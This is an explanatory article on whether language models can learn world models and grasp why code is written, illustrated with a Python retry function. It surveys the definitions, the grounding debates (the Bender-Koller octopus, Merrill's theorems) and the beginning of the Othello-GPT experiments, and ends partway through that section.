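# Whether language models can learn a world model good enough to understand why code is written

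## The question, and four things "world model" can mean

A language model is a neural network trained to assign a probability to each possible next piece of text. After training on trillions of words of prose and code, these networks can hold conversations, solve competition mathematics problems and write working programs. Researchers disagree about what the networks learn. Some think they learn only an enormous stock of verbal patterns. Others think they also learn to represent the things the text is about, and often call such a representation a *world model*. In a 2024 talk, *Language Models as World Models*, the MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas asked whether networks trained to generate text build representations of its meaning, "and maybe even of the world described by that text".

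Code makes the question easier to test than prose does, because anyone can run a program to check a claim about its behaviour. A program often leaves out its author's reasons for writing it.

### How a language model learns

Text enters the network as tokens, each of them a word, part of a word or a symbol. At every position the network computes

$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1}),$$

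the probability of each token in its vocabulary given all the tokens before it. This is *next-token prediction*. The usual penalty for one position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. Suppose the text so far is `for i in range(` and the next token is `3`. A network that gave `3` a probability of 0.2 incurs a penalty of 1.61, and one that gave it 0.5 incurs 0.69. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers on its connections, to bring the penalty down, and does the same for the rest of the training text.

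The network computes probabilities from tokens through many layers. It first turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then revises every list, using a mechanism called attention to mix in information from earlier positions. The list for one position at one layer is called a *hidden state*. Nobody prescribes what its numbers stand for. Training shapes them only through their effect on the predictions, so experiments are needed to find out whether they stand for anything.

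Knowing that a network was trained to predict tokens does not tell us what mechanism it learned for doing so. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that such a network does nothing but predict tokens. Next-token prediction is also only part of a chatbot's training, since developers train it further on example conversations and on human rankings of answers. Right answers do not settle the question either. A model can give them for the wrong reasons, because the test resembled its training text or because some surface feature happened to go with the correct answer.

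### Three questions about one piece of code

Take a short function in the Python language that requests a web page:

```python
def fetch(url):
    for i in range(3):
        response = get(url)
        if response.status != 429:
            return response
        wait(2**i)
```

One question is about the code's *form*, meaning its observable text. The function makes up to three attempts, with `i` taking the values 0, 1 and 2. If the response has any status other than 429, which means "too many requests", the function returns it. Otherwise, it waits 2 to the power `i` seconds and continues the loop.

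What the code does depends on the server as well as the text. In computer science, a program's *execution semantics* is its meaning, defined as what it does, step by step, on each input. A *program trace* is the sequence of states the program passes through on one input. The trace against a server that always returns 429 is as follows:

| `i` | Server's answer | Wait | Total waited |
|---|---|---|---|
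| 0 | 429 | 1 second | 1 second |
| 1 | 429 | 2 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 2 | 429 | 4 seconds | 7 seconds |

The loop then ends and the function returns nothing. The last wait is useless because no attempt follows it, but it belongs in the trace because the computer still performs it. Code can also change form without changing behaviour. If a programmer replaced `2**i` with a written-out list of the delays 1, 2 and 4, the trace of attempts and waits would stay the same.

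The code doesn't show why someone wrote it this way or, in particular, why they chose 3. Suppose the caller, the program that uses `fetch`, gives up after 10 seconds. Ignoring the time the requests themselves take, the waiting for *n* refused attempts adds up to 2ⁿ − 1 seconds: 7 seconds for three attempts and 15 for four. So 3 is the largest number of attempts that keeps the function within the caller's limit when the server refuses every time. That is the *purpose* of the 3. The purpose of a piece of code is the reason it exists and has the form it has, given what its author wanted and the conditions it had to meet. If someone raised the caller's limit to 20 seconds, `fetch` would run exactly as before, but the reason for the 3 would be gone.

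A perfect account of the trace therefore leaves the third question open. The "world" that a world model has to represent also depends on what is being explained. For the trace, it is a running program and the server's responses, while for the purpose it includes a caller, a deadline and a person who made a choice.

### What researchers mean by a world model

The idea of a world model is older than artificial intelligence. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who in 1943 imagined an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head, on which it could try out alternatives and pick the best before it moved. Craik meant "model" almost literally, as a physical system with a "relation-structure" similar to that of the process it imitates. One of his examples is Lord Kelvin's machine for predicting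 tides. The operator translates the outside process into positions of gears, the machinery moves the gears to new positions, and the operator translates those into a forecast. Craik saw the same three stages in human reasoning. By his definition, a model must have parts that work the way the process does, at least in the respects that matter at the moment.

Early AI researchers built such models by hand. SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s, used a small built-in model of blocks on a table to answer questions about them. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on the approach, because hand-built models did not scale to realistic settings.

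Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the results of its actions, has a narrower and more formal definition. Here a world model is a next-state predictor:

$$P(\text{next state} \mid \text{state}, \text{action}).$$

The predictor takes the current state and an action, and returns a probability for each possible next state. A planner can apply it repeatedly to simulate a sequence of actions. For `fetch`, suppose the state is the number of attempts made and the seconds waited, the action is one more pass through the loop, and the server refuses each request with probability *q*. From the state (1 attempt, 1 second), the next state is (2 attempts, 3 seconds) with probability *q*, and "finished" with probability 1 − *q*.

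The formula leaves open what counts as a state. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026), a draft opinion paper, points out that every language model therefore fits it. If the state is the text so far and the action is adding one token, the next state is certain to be the old text with the new token on the end. Dubois calls this a degenerate case, since the transition is trivial and everything of interest lies in the choice of token. The argument is sound but proves little, because a network that produced tokens at random would also count as a world model. The more interesting half of the paper separates the interface, which consists of tokens, from the hidden states behind it, which might hold something richer.

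In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who has written widely on machine understanding, uses a more demanding definition. She describes the models in human heads as "compressed, simulatable models" of parts of the world. They must also reflect what causes what and allow people to make predictions. *Compressed* rules out a list of every case. *Simulatable* means that a person can start the model from any situation they choose and run it forward. The causal requirement is the hardest to meet. Her example is a street photograph of a woman on a phone, with other people and a dog near a crosswalk. People who see it can say what would happen if an approaching driver honked.

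Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, starts from software engineering. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* (June 2025), he defined world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of some set of entities. Examples include a chess program's record of which piece stands on which square and a video game's list of characters and their locations. An engineer can point to where such a program stores a fact and to the procedure that changes it. Marcus objects that nobody can do this with a language model. His evidence came from systems available that month. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then made that move in a game.

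In a footnote, Marcus distinguishes his use of "world model" from a model that predicts the next state. He suspects that next-state prediction will not be enough for general intelligence, but concedes that a broad enough reading of "state" might cover any sort of model. He also does not require a data structure that somebody designed. He counts as solid the finding that a network trained on moves of the board game Othello appears to keep track of the board, even though no engineer programmed a board into it. His definition therefore mainly requires that the representation last and stay up to date.

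These definitions have different requirements. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025), a study of networks that learn the rules of simple planning problems, separates a representation of states from a model of how states evolve, and says planning needs both. Other researchers use the term for the representation alone. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) defines a spatial world model as a linear representation of physical space and the arrangement of objects in it, without requiring a model of how that arrangement changes.

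### Four claims, from weaker to stronger

Because "world model" can mean so many things, it is safer to ask exactly what someone claims about a given network. Four claims recur in the literature.

The weakest is an *encoded state*: an observer can read the situation from the hidden states. The tool for this is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact from hidden states. Feed a language model the text of `fetch` and a record of the server's answers, and train a probe to recover the current value of `i`. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the idea a precise form. Write *W* for the world, *α* for the process that turns the world into input text, and *f₁* for the part of the network that turns text into hidden states. Let *φ* pick out the fact of interest from the world directly, and let *g* be the probe.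 The network contains a model of that fact if

$$\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha .$$

One can find the value of `i` by inspecting the running program, or by passing the text through the network and applying the probe. If the equation holds, both methods give the same value. Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately.

The equation is trivial without restrictions. If *g* can be any function, a powerful enough probe could compute the answer itself from a hidden state that only preserved the text, so Li and colleagues allow only simple probes, such as linear ones. They add that an equally simple function should not be able to recover the fact from the input. If a probe recovers `i` from a log containing the line "i is now 2", we learn nothing about the network. The same applies to the output, because if the network's task is to print `i`, we would expect to find `i` inside it.

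Even a reliable probe may find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues give the example of a hidden state with two parts, where the first contains the world model and the rest of the network reads only the second. The claim of a *used state* is that the model's output depends on the encoding, which rules this case out. To test the claim, researchers make an *activation edit*, in which they change a hidden state during a run and check whether the output changes as predicted. If they overwrite the encoding of `i` = 1 with that of `i` = 2, the model's forecast of the next wait should change from 2 seconds to 4. Millière and Buckner make the same distinction between an information condition and a use condition, and report that philosophers of mind commonly require both before they call something a representation. Li and colleagues call a model that passes this test a "causal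 world model", which invites confusion because "causal" refers to cause and effect inside the network.

A network could use an encoding of `i` but update it correctly after one phrasing of the server's refusal and incorrectly after another. The third claim, a *coherent model*, is that the model treats equal situations alike, keeps different ones apart and updates them by the right rules. Two refusals should leave `fetch` in the same state whether the text reports them as log lines or as a sentence. After three seconds of waiting, having one attempt left should stay distinct from having none. Measuring coherence takes some formal work, which has its own section below.

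The strongest of the four is a *causal model*, which gives right answers about what would follow from an *intervention*. An intervention sets a variable in the world from outside, regardless of what normally determines it. Suppose someone changes the 3 in `fetch` to a 4 while the server keeps refusing. The function now waits a total of 15 seconds, and the caller stops waiting 5 seconds before the function finishes. Predicting the 15-second wait takes a model of the program, and predicting that the caller will leave first also takes a model of the caller.

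Each claim asserts more than the one before it, but success at a later one does not automatically prove the earlier ones. A network might answer many questions about interventions correctly even though every probe researchers tried on it failed because they had looked for the wrong encoding. Each claim is also about a particular fact or domain. The same network might have a coherent model of the loop in `fetch` but no encoding of the caller's deadline.

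### A lookup table and a clockwork solar system

Mitchell reports a scale of models, devised by Andreas, that helps to show where the boundaries between the meanings of "world model" lie. It runs from a lookup table through a map and an orrery (a clockwork model of the planets) to a full simulator.

Li and colleagues mention a program that plays back tic-tac-toe boards from a table of move sequences. A version of this program could list one legal next move for every possible sequence of earlier moves, with the rows in no particular order. It would never make an illegal move, but during a game it would only select rows, and no simple function maps an arbitrary row number to the positions of the crosses and noughts. So it has no encoded board state for an activation edit to change.

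Ignoring games that end early, players can fill the nine squares in 362,880 orders, but there are at most 19,683 ways to mark the squares or leave them blank. Many rows of the table therefore lead to the same board, and their entries agree only if whoever filled in the table made them agree. A flawless table would pass a test of coherence that checked only outputs, even though it has no state to update. This is one reason to look inside a system as well as at its answers.

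The table can't be used to predict the effects of interventions. A table for `fetch` needs only four rows, for zero, one, two or three refusals, with total waits of 0, 1, 3 and 7 seconds. Changing the 3 in the code to a 4 leaves all four rows true but allows a fourth refusal. The table has no row for that case and nothing from which to derive its total wait of 15 seconds.

Language models are not tables of this kind. Millière and Buckner compare them with a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which converses by searching a database of all possible exchanges. They point out that language models memorise some passages word for word, but can memorise only so much and also produce text that is not in their training data. The table is useful because it shows that a system could be accurate without any of the four claims being true of it.

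The orrery is a world model in more of these senses. Anyone can read the position of Mars from the angle of its arm, so the state is encoded. If someone loosens the arm and sets it ten degrees ahead, every later reading for Mars will be ten degrees ahead, so the state is also used. (If a date dial turned with the crank but drove nothing, the date would be encoded but unused.) Turning the crank twelve times forward and two back leaves the gears where ten turns forward would have left them, and the orrery behaves the same way from then on. The gear ratios serve as update rules. To the extent that the maker cut the gears well, the orrery is a coherent model of where the planets go.

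The orrery is not a causal model. Mitchell's test question is how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun's mass rose by five percent, and no gear in the orrery corresponds to mass. A simulator built on Newton's law of gravitation could show the change. If the mass rose suddenly, and if we treat the present orbit as a circle, the Earth would move on an ellipse closer to the Sun, with a year of about 332 days. Removing Jupiter from the orrery would also leave the other planets' motion unchanged, whereas the real planets would drift from their former paths without Jupiter's pull.

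MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) notes that Johannes Kepler's laws accurately predicted the positions of the planets decades before Isaac Newton found the underlying principles. Newton's formulas also applied to cannonballs and tides. Kepler could therefore predict accurately in one domain without the knowledge that carried over to others.

### How two disputants can both be right

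Two researchers could study the same language model with `fetch` and reach opposite conclusions because they mean different things by "world model". The first trains a probe that reads `i` from the hidden states, edits the encoding, and sees the predicted wait change from 2 seconds to 4. She reports that the model has a world model. The second tells the model about the caller's 10-second limit, raises the limit to 20 seconds, and asks how many attempts the function should now make. The answer should be 4, since four refused attempts take 15 seconds and five take 31, but the model still answers 3. He reports that it has no world model. Neither is mistaken, because she has shown a used state for the loop and he has found a failure of causal modelling about the deadline.

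Published disputes have gone much the same way. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that the hidden states of Llama-2, a language model from Meta, contain linear representations of geographic space and calendar time. Marcus, in *muddles about models*, replied that finding correlations with space or time does not amount to finding a causal, semantic model, though he granted that it all depends on what one means by "model". The two positions are compatible under the four claims, because a network can encode space and time without having a causal model of them. Li and colleagues have a different reservation about the same finding. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of the world, so the network's map may have come mostly from the data. This reservation applies even to the weakest of the four claims, and changing the definition of "model" does not resolve it.

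Dubois and Marcus seem furthest apart, but they use "world model" differently. Dubois says every language model is a world model, and the containment argument for this concerns a formal class so broad that any language model belongs to it. Marcus says no language model has a proper world model, which would need to keep lasting records of things in the world. Li and colleagues say they have watched heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about, and this difference in meaning could easily cause another.

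Even with these meanings separated, researchers still disagree about what a model can learn from text at all. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, claims that a network trained to predict the next word learns a "compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world, including people's hopes and motivations. Applied to code, that would cover the author's reasons as well as the program's behaviour, which is much more than an encoded state. Tenenbaum (2026), a cognitive scientist who builds computational models of human thought, places causal reasoning and world modelling among the capabilities that lie outside language, and concludes that language alone is not enough to build a thinking machine. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, and the philosopher Jacob Browning go further, writing that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence, however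 long it is trained. In a 2022 survey, researchers in language processing split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

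## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

The best-known sceptical argument comes from the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020). In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), they argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, even in principle. The leading models of the day, BERT and GPT-2, were tiny by present standards, but if the argument is sound, more text and a larger network make no difference.

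### Meaning as a link to something outside language

Bender and Koller count speech as form too, since the movements of a speaker's mouth are as observable as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I,$$

where *E* is the set of expressions and *I* is the set of communicative intents, the things people use expressions to get across. *M* is then a set of pairs (*e*, *i*). One pair might consist of the sentence "Open the window!" and the speaker's wish that the listener open a particular window. To understand an expression is to get from *e* to *i*. The intents concern things outside language, though these can be as abstract as a bank account or a computer's file system.

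Linguists distinguish a speaker's intent from an expression's *standing meaning*, the part of its meaning that stays constant across uses. A speaker picks an expression whose standing meaning suits the intent, and the listener works back to the intent using whatever else they know about the situation. In one of the paper's examples, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon" for the camera. The listener can tell from the standing meaning of "Napoleon" that the word refers to a French emperor. To work out the intended pose, with one hand inside the coat, the listener also has to know something about portraits and guess what the photographer wants.

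Given these definitions, the argument needs two more premises:

- A language model's training data contain only expressions, the *e* in each pair.
- Expressions alone do not carry enough information to show a learner which intents, or which standing meanings, go with them.

It follows that next-token prediction can teach neither kind of meaning. The argument depends mostly on the claim about information. People sometimes infer what they cannot observe from its effects, as astronomers inferred Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Text is an effect of what its writers meant, and Bender and Koller agree that a model trained on it learns some "reflection" of meaning, but they deny that the reflection is enough.

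Because the argument defines meaning by intents, it also applies to why code is written. For programs, the paper simplifies by treating the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs, which is execution semantics. But programmers also write for one another, and whoever wrote `fetch` also intended to keep the retries within the caller's 10 seconds. The general definition covers that intent too, but the form gives much less evidence of it. Any limit from 7 seconds up to just under 15 would have led to the same 3, so nobody can recover the 10 from the function alone, however well they know Python. A reply showing that text can teach execution semantics may therefore not show that it can teach purpose.

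### The octopus

In the paper's central thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate uninhabited islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see either island, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. It also notices that certain words appear in similar contexts and can replace one another. Feeling lonely, O then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

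O manages small talk well, because it only requires coherent replies. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went. O has never connected "rope" or "coconut" with any object, so it cannot try the design. At best, it can draw on B's answers to similar messages, perhaps ones about mangos and nails, and reply "Cool idea, great job!" A accepts this because she assumes that anyone who writes English means something by it. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O cannot give a useful answer. GPT-2 generated "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller prompted it with the bear message.

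The story's prediction that a learner with only form will eventually give itself away has held up poorly. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) pointed out that the language models of the time often gave plausible replies to questions like the one about the catapult. Most chatbots have had further training on human judgements, so their success is not a clean test of a learner with form alone, but it does make the bear example weak support for the argument. Coelho Mollo and Millière changed the story so that the castaways might never notice the swap.

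The story also contains a claim about meaning, which still stands after the change. Even if every one of O's replies is useful, one can still ask whether the word "coconut" in them is about coconuts, or whether A supplies all the meaning when she reads it. This is a question about grounding, the connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for. Evidence that a model answers well does not settle the question, because a model can be competent without its words referring to anything.

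### A learner with nothing but Java

Bender and Koller then give a narrower case. They imagine training a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, without a compiler (the software that translates code into instructions for a machine) or any sample inputs or outputs. The model is then asked to run a program and report the result. In a companion case, the training data is English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to link the two, and the model is asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous and say that this is the point. Anyone who knows what Java programs mean can run them, but nothing in this training data shows what happens when a program runs.

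Colleagues objected that real code on GitHub includes unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether other code gives the expected result. A test of the delays in `fetch` might read:

```python
assert [2**i for i in range(3)] == [1, 2, 4]
```

Someone who knew no Python but saw many thousands of such lines could start to work out what `range` and `**` do. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java this way, but only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret unit tests. They said such a learner has partial grounding in addition to form.

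The condition looks too strong. When a network in training reaches the `== [` in the line above, its penalty is lower the more probability it gives to `1`, and later to `2` and `4`. One way to predict these tokens is to work out the left-hand side. The network doesn't need to be told that the line is a test, because the next tokens are the program's output. Whether networks learn to compute such outputs or find some shortcut is an empirical question, which later experiments on a small programming language called Karel investigated.

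Unit tests are only one kind of record. Tutorials also print results under the code that produced them, and programmers who ask for help online paste in their error messages. The expression `1/0` followed by `ZeroDivisionError: division by zero` pairs code with its behaviour, just as a test does. Such pairs directly challenge the premise that training data contain only form. Printed output is still text, as a sceptic could object, but it is also part of what the program does, and the training data can preserve it exactly, whereas a sentence about a coconut cannot contain the coconut. The Java argument may well be right about a corpus with every input and output removed, but language models do not train on such a corpus.

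### Stochastic parrots

In 2021 Bender, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave the sceptical view its most famous phrase in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper describes a language model as stitching together sequences of words according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". Unlike the octopus argument, which is about what a model can learn, the phrase describes how a model produces text.

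The paper is mainly about the risks of large language models. Training them takes a great deal of money and energy, and they can absorb biases that nobody has looked for. People also readily attribute meaning to fluent text, as A does with the octopus's messages, and may trust it more than they should. This last risk exists whether or not models can learn meaning from text alone.

The phrase adds little as an argument about meaning. A network that worked out `[1, 2, 4]` by going through the loop would also pick its tokens by probability, so concluding from the probabilities that nothing else is going on would be the redescription fallacy again.

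### What a learner can get from assertions

The dispute over unit tests became a mathematical one when Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked what a learner could get from an unlimited supply of them. Write $v(e \mid \kappa)$ for the value of an expression *e* in a context *κ*, the program text around it. An *assertion query* tells the learner whether two expressions have the same value in a given context:

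$$A(e, e' \mid \kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v(e \mid \kappa) = v(e' \mid \kappa) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The learner can query any two expressions in any context. Real text provides much less information, since it contains only the assertions programmers happened to write.

Merrill and colleagues grant that a learner with only text lacks meaning if meaning is a link to objects in the world. They test for something weaker, which they call *emulation*: can the learner at least keep track of which expressions have the same value? The learner *μ* turns each expression into a representation and may make queries while it does so, but has to finish in finite time. A separate procedure *δ*, which can make no queries, then compares two representations. Emulation succeeds if

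$$v(e \mid \kappa) = v(e' \mid \kappa) \iff \delta(\mu(e), \mu(e') \mid \kappa) = 1$$

for every context, every pair of expressions that are valid in it, and every language that the learner might be facing.

Their first theorem is a positive result for *strongly transparent* languages, such as simple arithmetic, in which an expression has the same value wherever it is valid. The proof gives a procedure that goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, checks whether each one equals the given expression, and returns the position of the first that does. The search stops at `4` for both `2+2` and `1+3`, so both expressions get the same number. It always ends, because at worst it reaches the expression itself.

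Most real code is not strongly transparent. In `x = 2; x + 6` the value of `x` depends on the statement before it, and in `fetch` the variable `i` takes three values in turn. To show that emulation can fail in such cases, Merrill and colleagues built a family of tiny languages based on Python. A typical program is:

```python
def leq():
    return 5 < M

print(leq())
```

Other programs replace the 5 with a different whole number. Within one language, `M` has a fixed value, which may be infinite, but the learner does not know it. The learner must determine when `leq()` has the same value as `True`.

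Suppose the learner asks about the programs containing 1, 10 and 1,000, and is told each time that the values match. These answers are consistent with both an infinite `M` and an `M` of 1,001, so the learner builds the same representations in both cases, and *δ* must give the same results. But for the program containing 1,001, `leq()` is true if `M` is infinite and false if `M` is 1,001, so *δ* must be wrong in one of the two cases. If the learner also asks about 1,000,000, the same problem arises at 1,000,001, and no finite number of queries can remove it.

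The theorem depends on the learner lacking one piece of information, the value of `M`. A learner who knew `M` would have no difficulty with this language, so the theorem does not show that emulation fails for every language with variables. It also requires perfect emulation over infinitely many programs. According to a footnote in the paper, a limit on the size of the numbers would let the learner find `M` by repeated halving, which takes about 20 queries for numbers up to a million. A person with a flawless knowledge of Python would face the same problem, because nothing about Python reveals `M`, so the theorem does not establish a difference between networks and people.

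Merrill and colleagues also say that the learner could not emulate speakers' intents even if the queries revealed them. This follows for intents that depend on a hidden, unbounded quantity, as `leq()` depends on `M`, but it does not prove that a programmer's reasons are unlearnable in general.

A follow-up study, *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), trained networks on text in an artificial logical language. When the researchers removed strong transparency and kept everything else the same, the networks became substantially worse at emulating meaning. Strong transparency therefore seems to matter in training as well as in the proofs, although a drop in performance is a much weaker result than a proof of impossibility.

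### Meaning as a role among other concepts

The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill reject the definition of meaning that the sceptical argument starts from. On their view, as Millière and Buckner describe it, a concept gets its meaning from its relationships to other concepts. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful even though no such machine exists, and so is "justice", even though it has no clear referent. People draw on these relationships whenever they write, so text contains a lot of evidence about them, and a language model could learn them without seeing anything.

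This is persuasive for much of a programming language. The word `and` doesn't stand for an object, so a learner that knows when a combined condition is true, given the truth of its two parts, knows everything `and` contributes to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think roles are enough in general, but they allow that structure alone may fix the meaning of logical connectives. The argument is less persuasive for `get(url)`, because what it returns depends on a server.

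The view has problems outside logic. Indefinitely many webs of concepts are internally coherent, and Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what picks out the one that fits our world. Millière and Buckner worry that if meaning depends on the whole web, as holism holds, changing one concept could change all the others. They are also unsure whether correlations between tokens amount to inferential roles. The standard version of the theory, Ned Block's, requires the web to connect sensory inputs with behaviour, and a system that only reads and writes text has neither in any straightforward sense.

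### Matching the shape of language to the shape of the world

One can also accept that meaning links words to things but deny that a learner needs to see both sides of the link. The computer scientist Anders Søgaard has argued along these lines. Words for similar colours tend to occur in similar contexts, so a network that learns from contexts may arrange its colour words much like the colours themselves, with red nearer to orange than to green. If the two arrangements have enough structure, one could match the words to the colours by lining them up.

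There is evidence of such likenesses. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a study in which Søgaard and colleagues compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 networks trained only on images. Søgaard's group could translate between the two kinds of internal representation with simple linear maps, and larger models matched better.

Structural likenesses are too easy to find, a problem philosophers have known about since the 1920s. Ten evenly spaced points match the floors of a building and the marks on a thermometer equally well. A richer structure has fewer natural matches, so the objection is weaker for a large and detailed space of words. Even then, a perfect match would show only that an observer could translate a network's representations into colours. Showing that the representations are about colours would take a further argument. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore hold that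 structural likeness can contribute to reference but cannot establish it.

### Reference through causes and selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière begin their own reply by separating five things that researchers call grounding. *Sensorimotor* grounding links a word to images or movements, *relational* grounding links it to other words, and *epistemic* grounding links it to entries in a store of knowledge. *Communicative* grounding is the process by which speakers settle on a shared use. *Referential* grounding links a representation to the thing it represents. They argue that only referential grounding answers the sceptic, because the others connect one representation with another and don't explain how any representation connects to the world.

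They then ask what makes an internal state refer to something, and borrow two conditions from the philosophy of mind. The first is causal. The state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. But this doesn't explain how a representation can be mistaken. Suppose a frog has a neural state that is usually triggered by flies but occasionally by bees. If only causes mattered, the state would mean "fly or bee" and would never be wrong. The second condition is therefore historical. Evolution or learning must have selected the state for tracking flies, so the state is in error when a bee triggers it.

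Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models meet the causal condition indirectly. The world affects people, people write text, and text shapes the network. People often refer to things this way too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they belong to a chain of speakers that leads back to someone who has.

The historical condition is harder to meet. Next-token prediction selects internal states for predicting tokens, a function that concerns only language. Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal instead to later training on human rankings. Workers rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt by standards that include truthfulness, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and further training adjusts the model to produce answers that this network scores highly. This training preserves states that help to produce true answers.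 Those states thereby acquire the function of representing the world accurately, so a false answer counts as a misrepresentation.

One might object that raters reward what they believe, which is not always true. The reply would be that what a representation is for matters here, not how often it is accurate, since animals also misrepresent a great deal, as prey often do when they react to predators that aren't there. For programs, the standard could be more direct, because developers can also train a model on the results of running its code.

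This reply contradicts Bender and Koller less than it seems to. Their argument concerns systems trained only to predict strings, and they say explicitly that it doesn't apply when the training data go beyond form. If a chatbot gets its grounding from human rankings of its answers, all their claims about the network before the rankings could still be true. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that models without such training can be grounded. For example, a prompt that gives a few colour names with their numerical codes and asks for the code of another colour sets a task that the model can get right or wrong about the world. Any grounding this provides would last only as long as the prompt, and this part of their argument is more contentious than the part about rankings.

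Millière and Buckner describe other replies that require less for words to refer. These build on Saul Kripke's account of names, in which a name refers through a chain of uses going back to an original naming. Speakers can refer to something even if they know almost nothing about it or have false beliefs about it. If a language model counts as a member of the linguistic community, its words could refer through the same kind of chain. But Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Some philosophers answer that the model's design substitutes for this intention, since its developers built it to continue existing patterns of use, while others drop the requirement.

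The idea that a language model's words inherit their meaning from earlier speakers does not easily explain new names. A model can draw a picture with typed characters and name its parts, even though no earlier speaker has used those names for those things. Such cases are common in programming, because almost every new function needs a name.

Millière and Buckner conclude that the answer depends on which theory of meaning one accepts, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts that referential grounding is the only kind that matters here, but maintains that the problem remains unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what a successful defence of reference would gain if reference were no evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they draw no conclusion about understanding. Reference is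 easy to achieve, especially on the inheritance view, where the word "server" in a model's output could refer to servers even if the model had not learned what `fetch` does when a server refuses a request. A model could also follow every step of the loop while philosophers still disagreed about whether its words refer. A theory of reference therefore cannot settle whether a network has an encoded state, let alone a causal model.

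### The poverty of text

LeCun argues that text contains too little information about the world, which is a separate objection from the one about reference. People learn most of what they know about the physical world by seeing and acting, much of it before they can read, and they seldom write it down because their readers already know it. A system trained on everything in print, he argues, would still lack most of common sense. LeCun has held this view as language models have improved, and he wants machines to learn from video and other sensory data instead.

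Sensory data would contain more information about the world than text does. Coelho Mollo and Millière explore how much this would change in another thought experiment, in which implants record everything millions of people see, hear and do over their lifetimes, and a network is trained to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would learn a great deal that no text contains. But it too would only be predicting data that people had generated, with no more direct contact with the world than a language model has. The two systems would differ in how much information their data carry. On this reading, LeCun's point is about the amount and kind of information, and it doesn't imply the barrier in principle that Bender and Koller claim.

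Studies of children suggest that even recordings with both sound and pictures are no substitute for interaction. Bender and Koller cite a report that Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. In an experiment, infants learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart after brief sessions with a live speaker, but not from television or radio. Television offers sights and sounds but no one who responds to the child or attends to the same toy, and Bender and Koller think children need that shared attention. These findings are about learning a language, so they don't show that video would fail to teach a machine how objects fall.

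How much text leaves out also depends on the subject. A program's source code and the rules of its language determine what the program does on a given input, and manuals explain those rules. Execution is therefore one of the subjects that text covers best. The reasons behind a program are closer to what LeCun has in mind, because programmers settle many of them in conversation or take them for granted, and never write them down.

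## Board states inside a model trained on Othello moves

It is hard to test what a network can learn about the world from ordinary text, because nobody can list everything the text describes. Board games avoid this problem because a record of the moves is text, the board is the world it describes, and a short program can compute the board from the moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network trained only on records of Othello moves represents the board. Their network, Othello-GPT, has become the best-known test case for the claims that a network encodes a state and that it uses that state.

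Two people play Othello on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the centre, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty tile so that one or more enemy discs lie in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then flips the trapped discs. A player with no such move misses a turn.

In the notation that Li and colleagues use, letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. Black starts on D4 and E5, and White on D5 and E4. Suppose Black opens at C5, which turns D5 black. White replies at C6, trapping D5 on the diagonal between C6 and E4, and turns it white again. This is the middle of the board after those two moves:

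| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | | | | | |
| **C** | | | ● | ○ | |
| **D** | | ● | ○ | | |
| **E** | | ○ | ● | | |
| **F** | | | | | |

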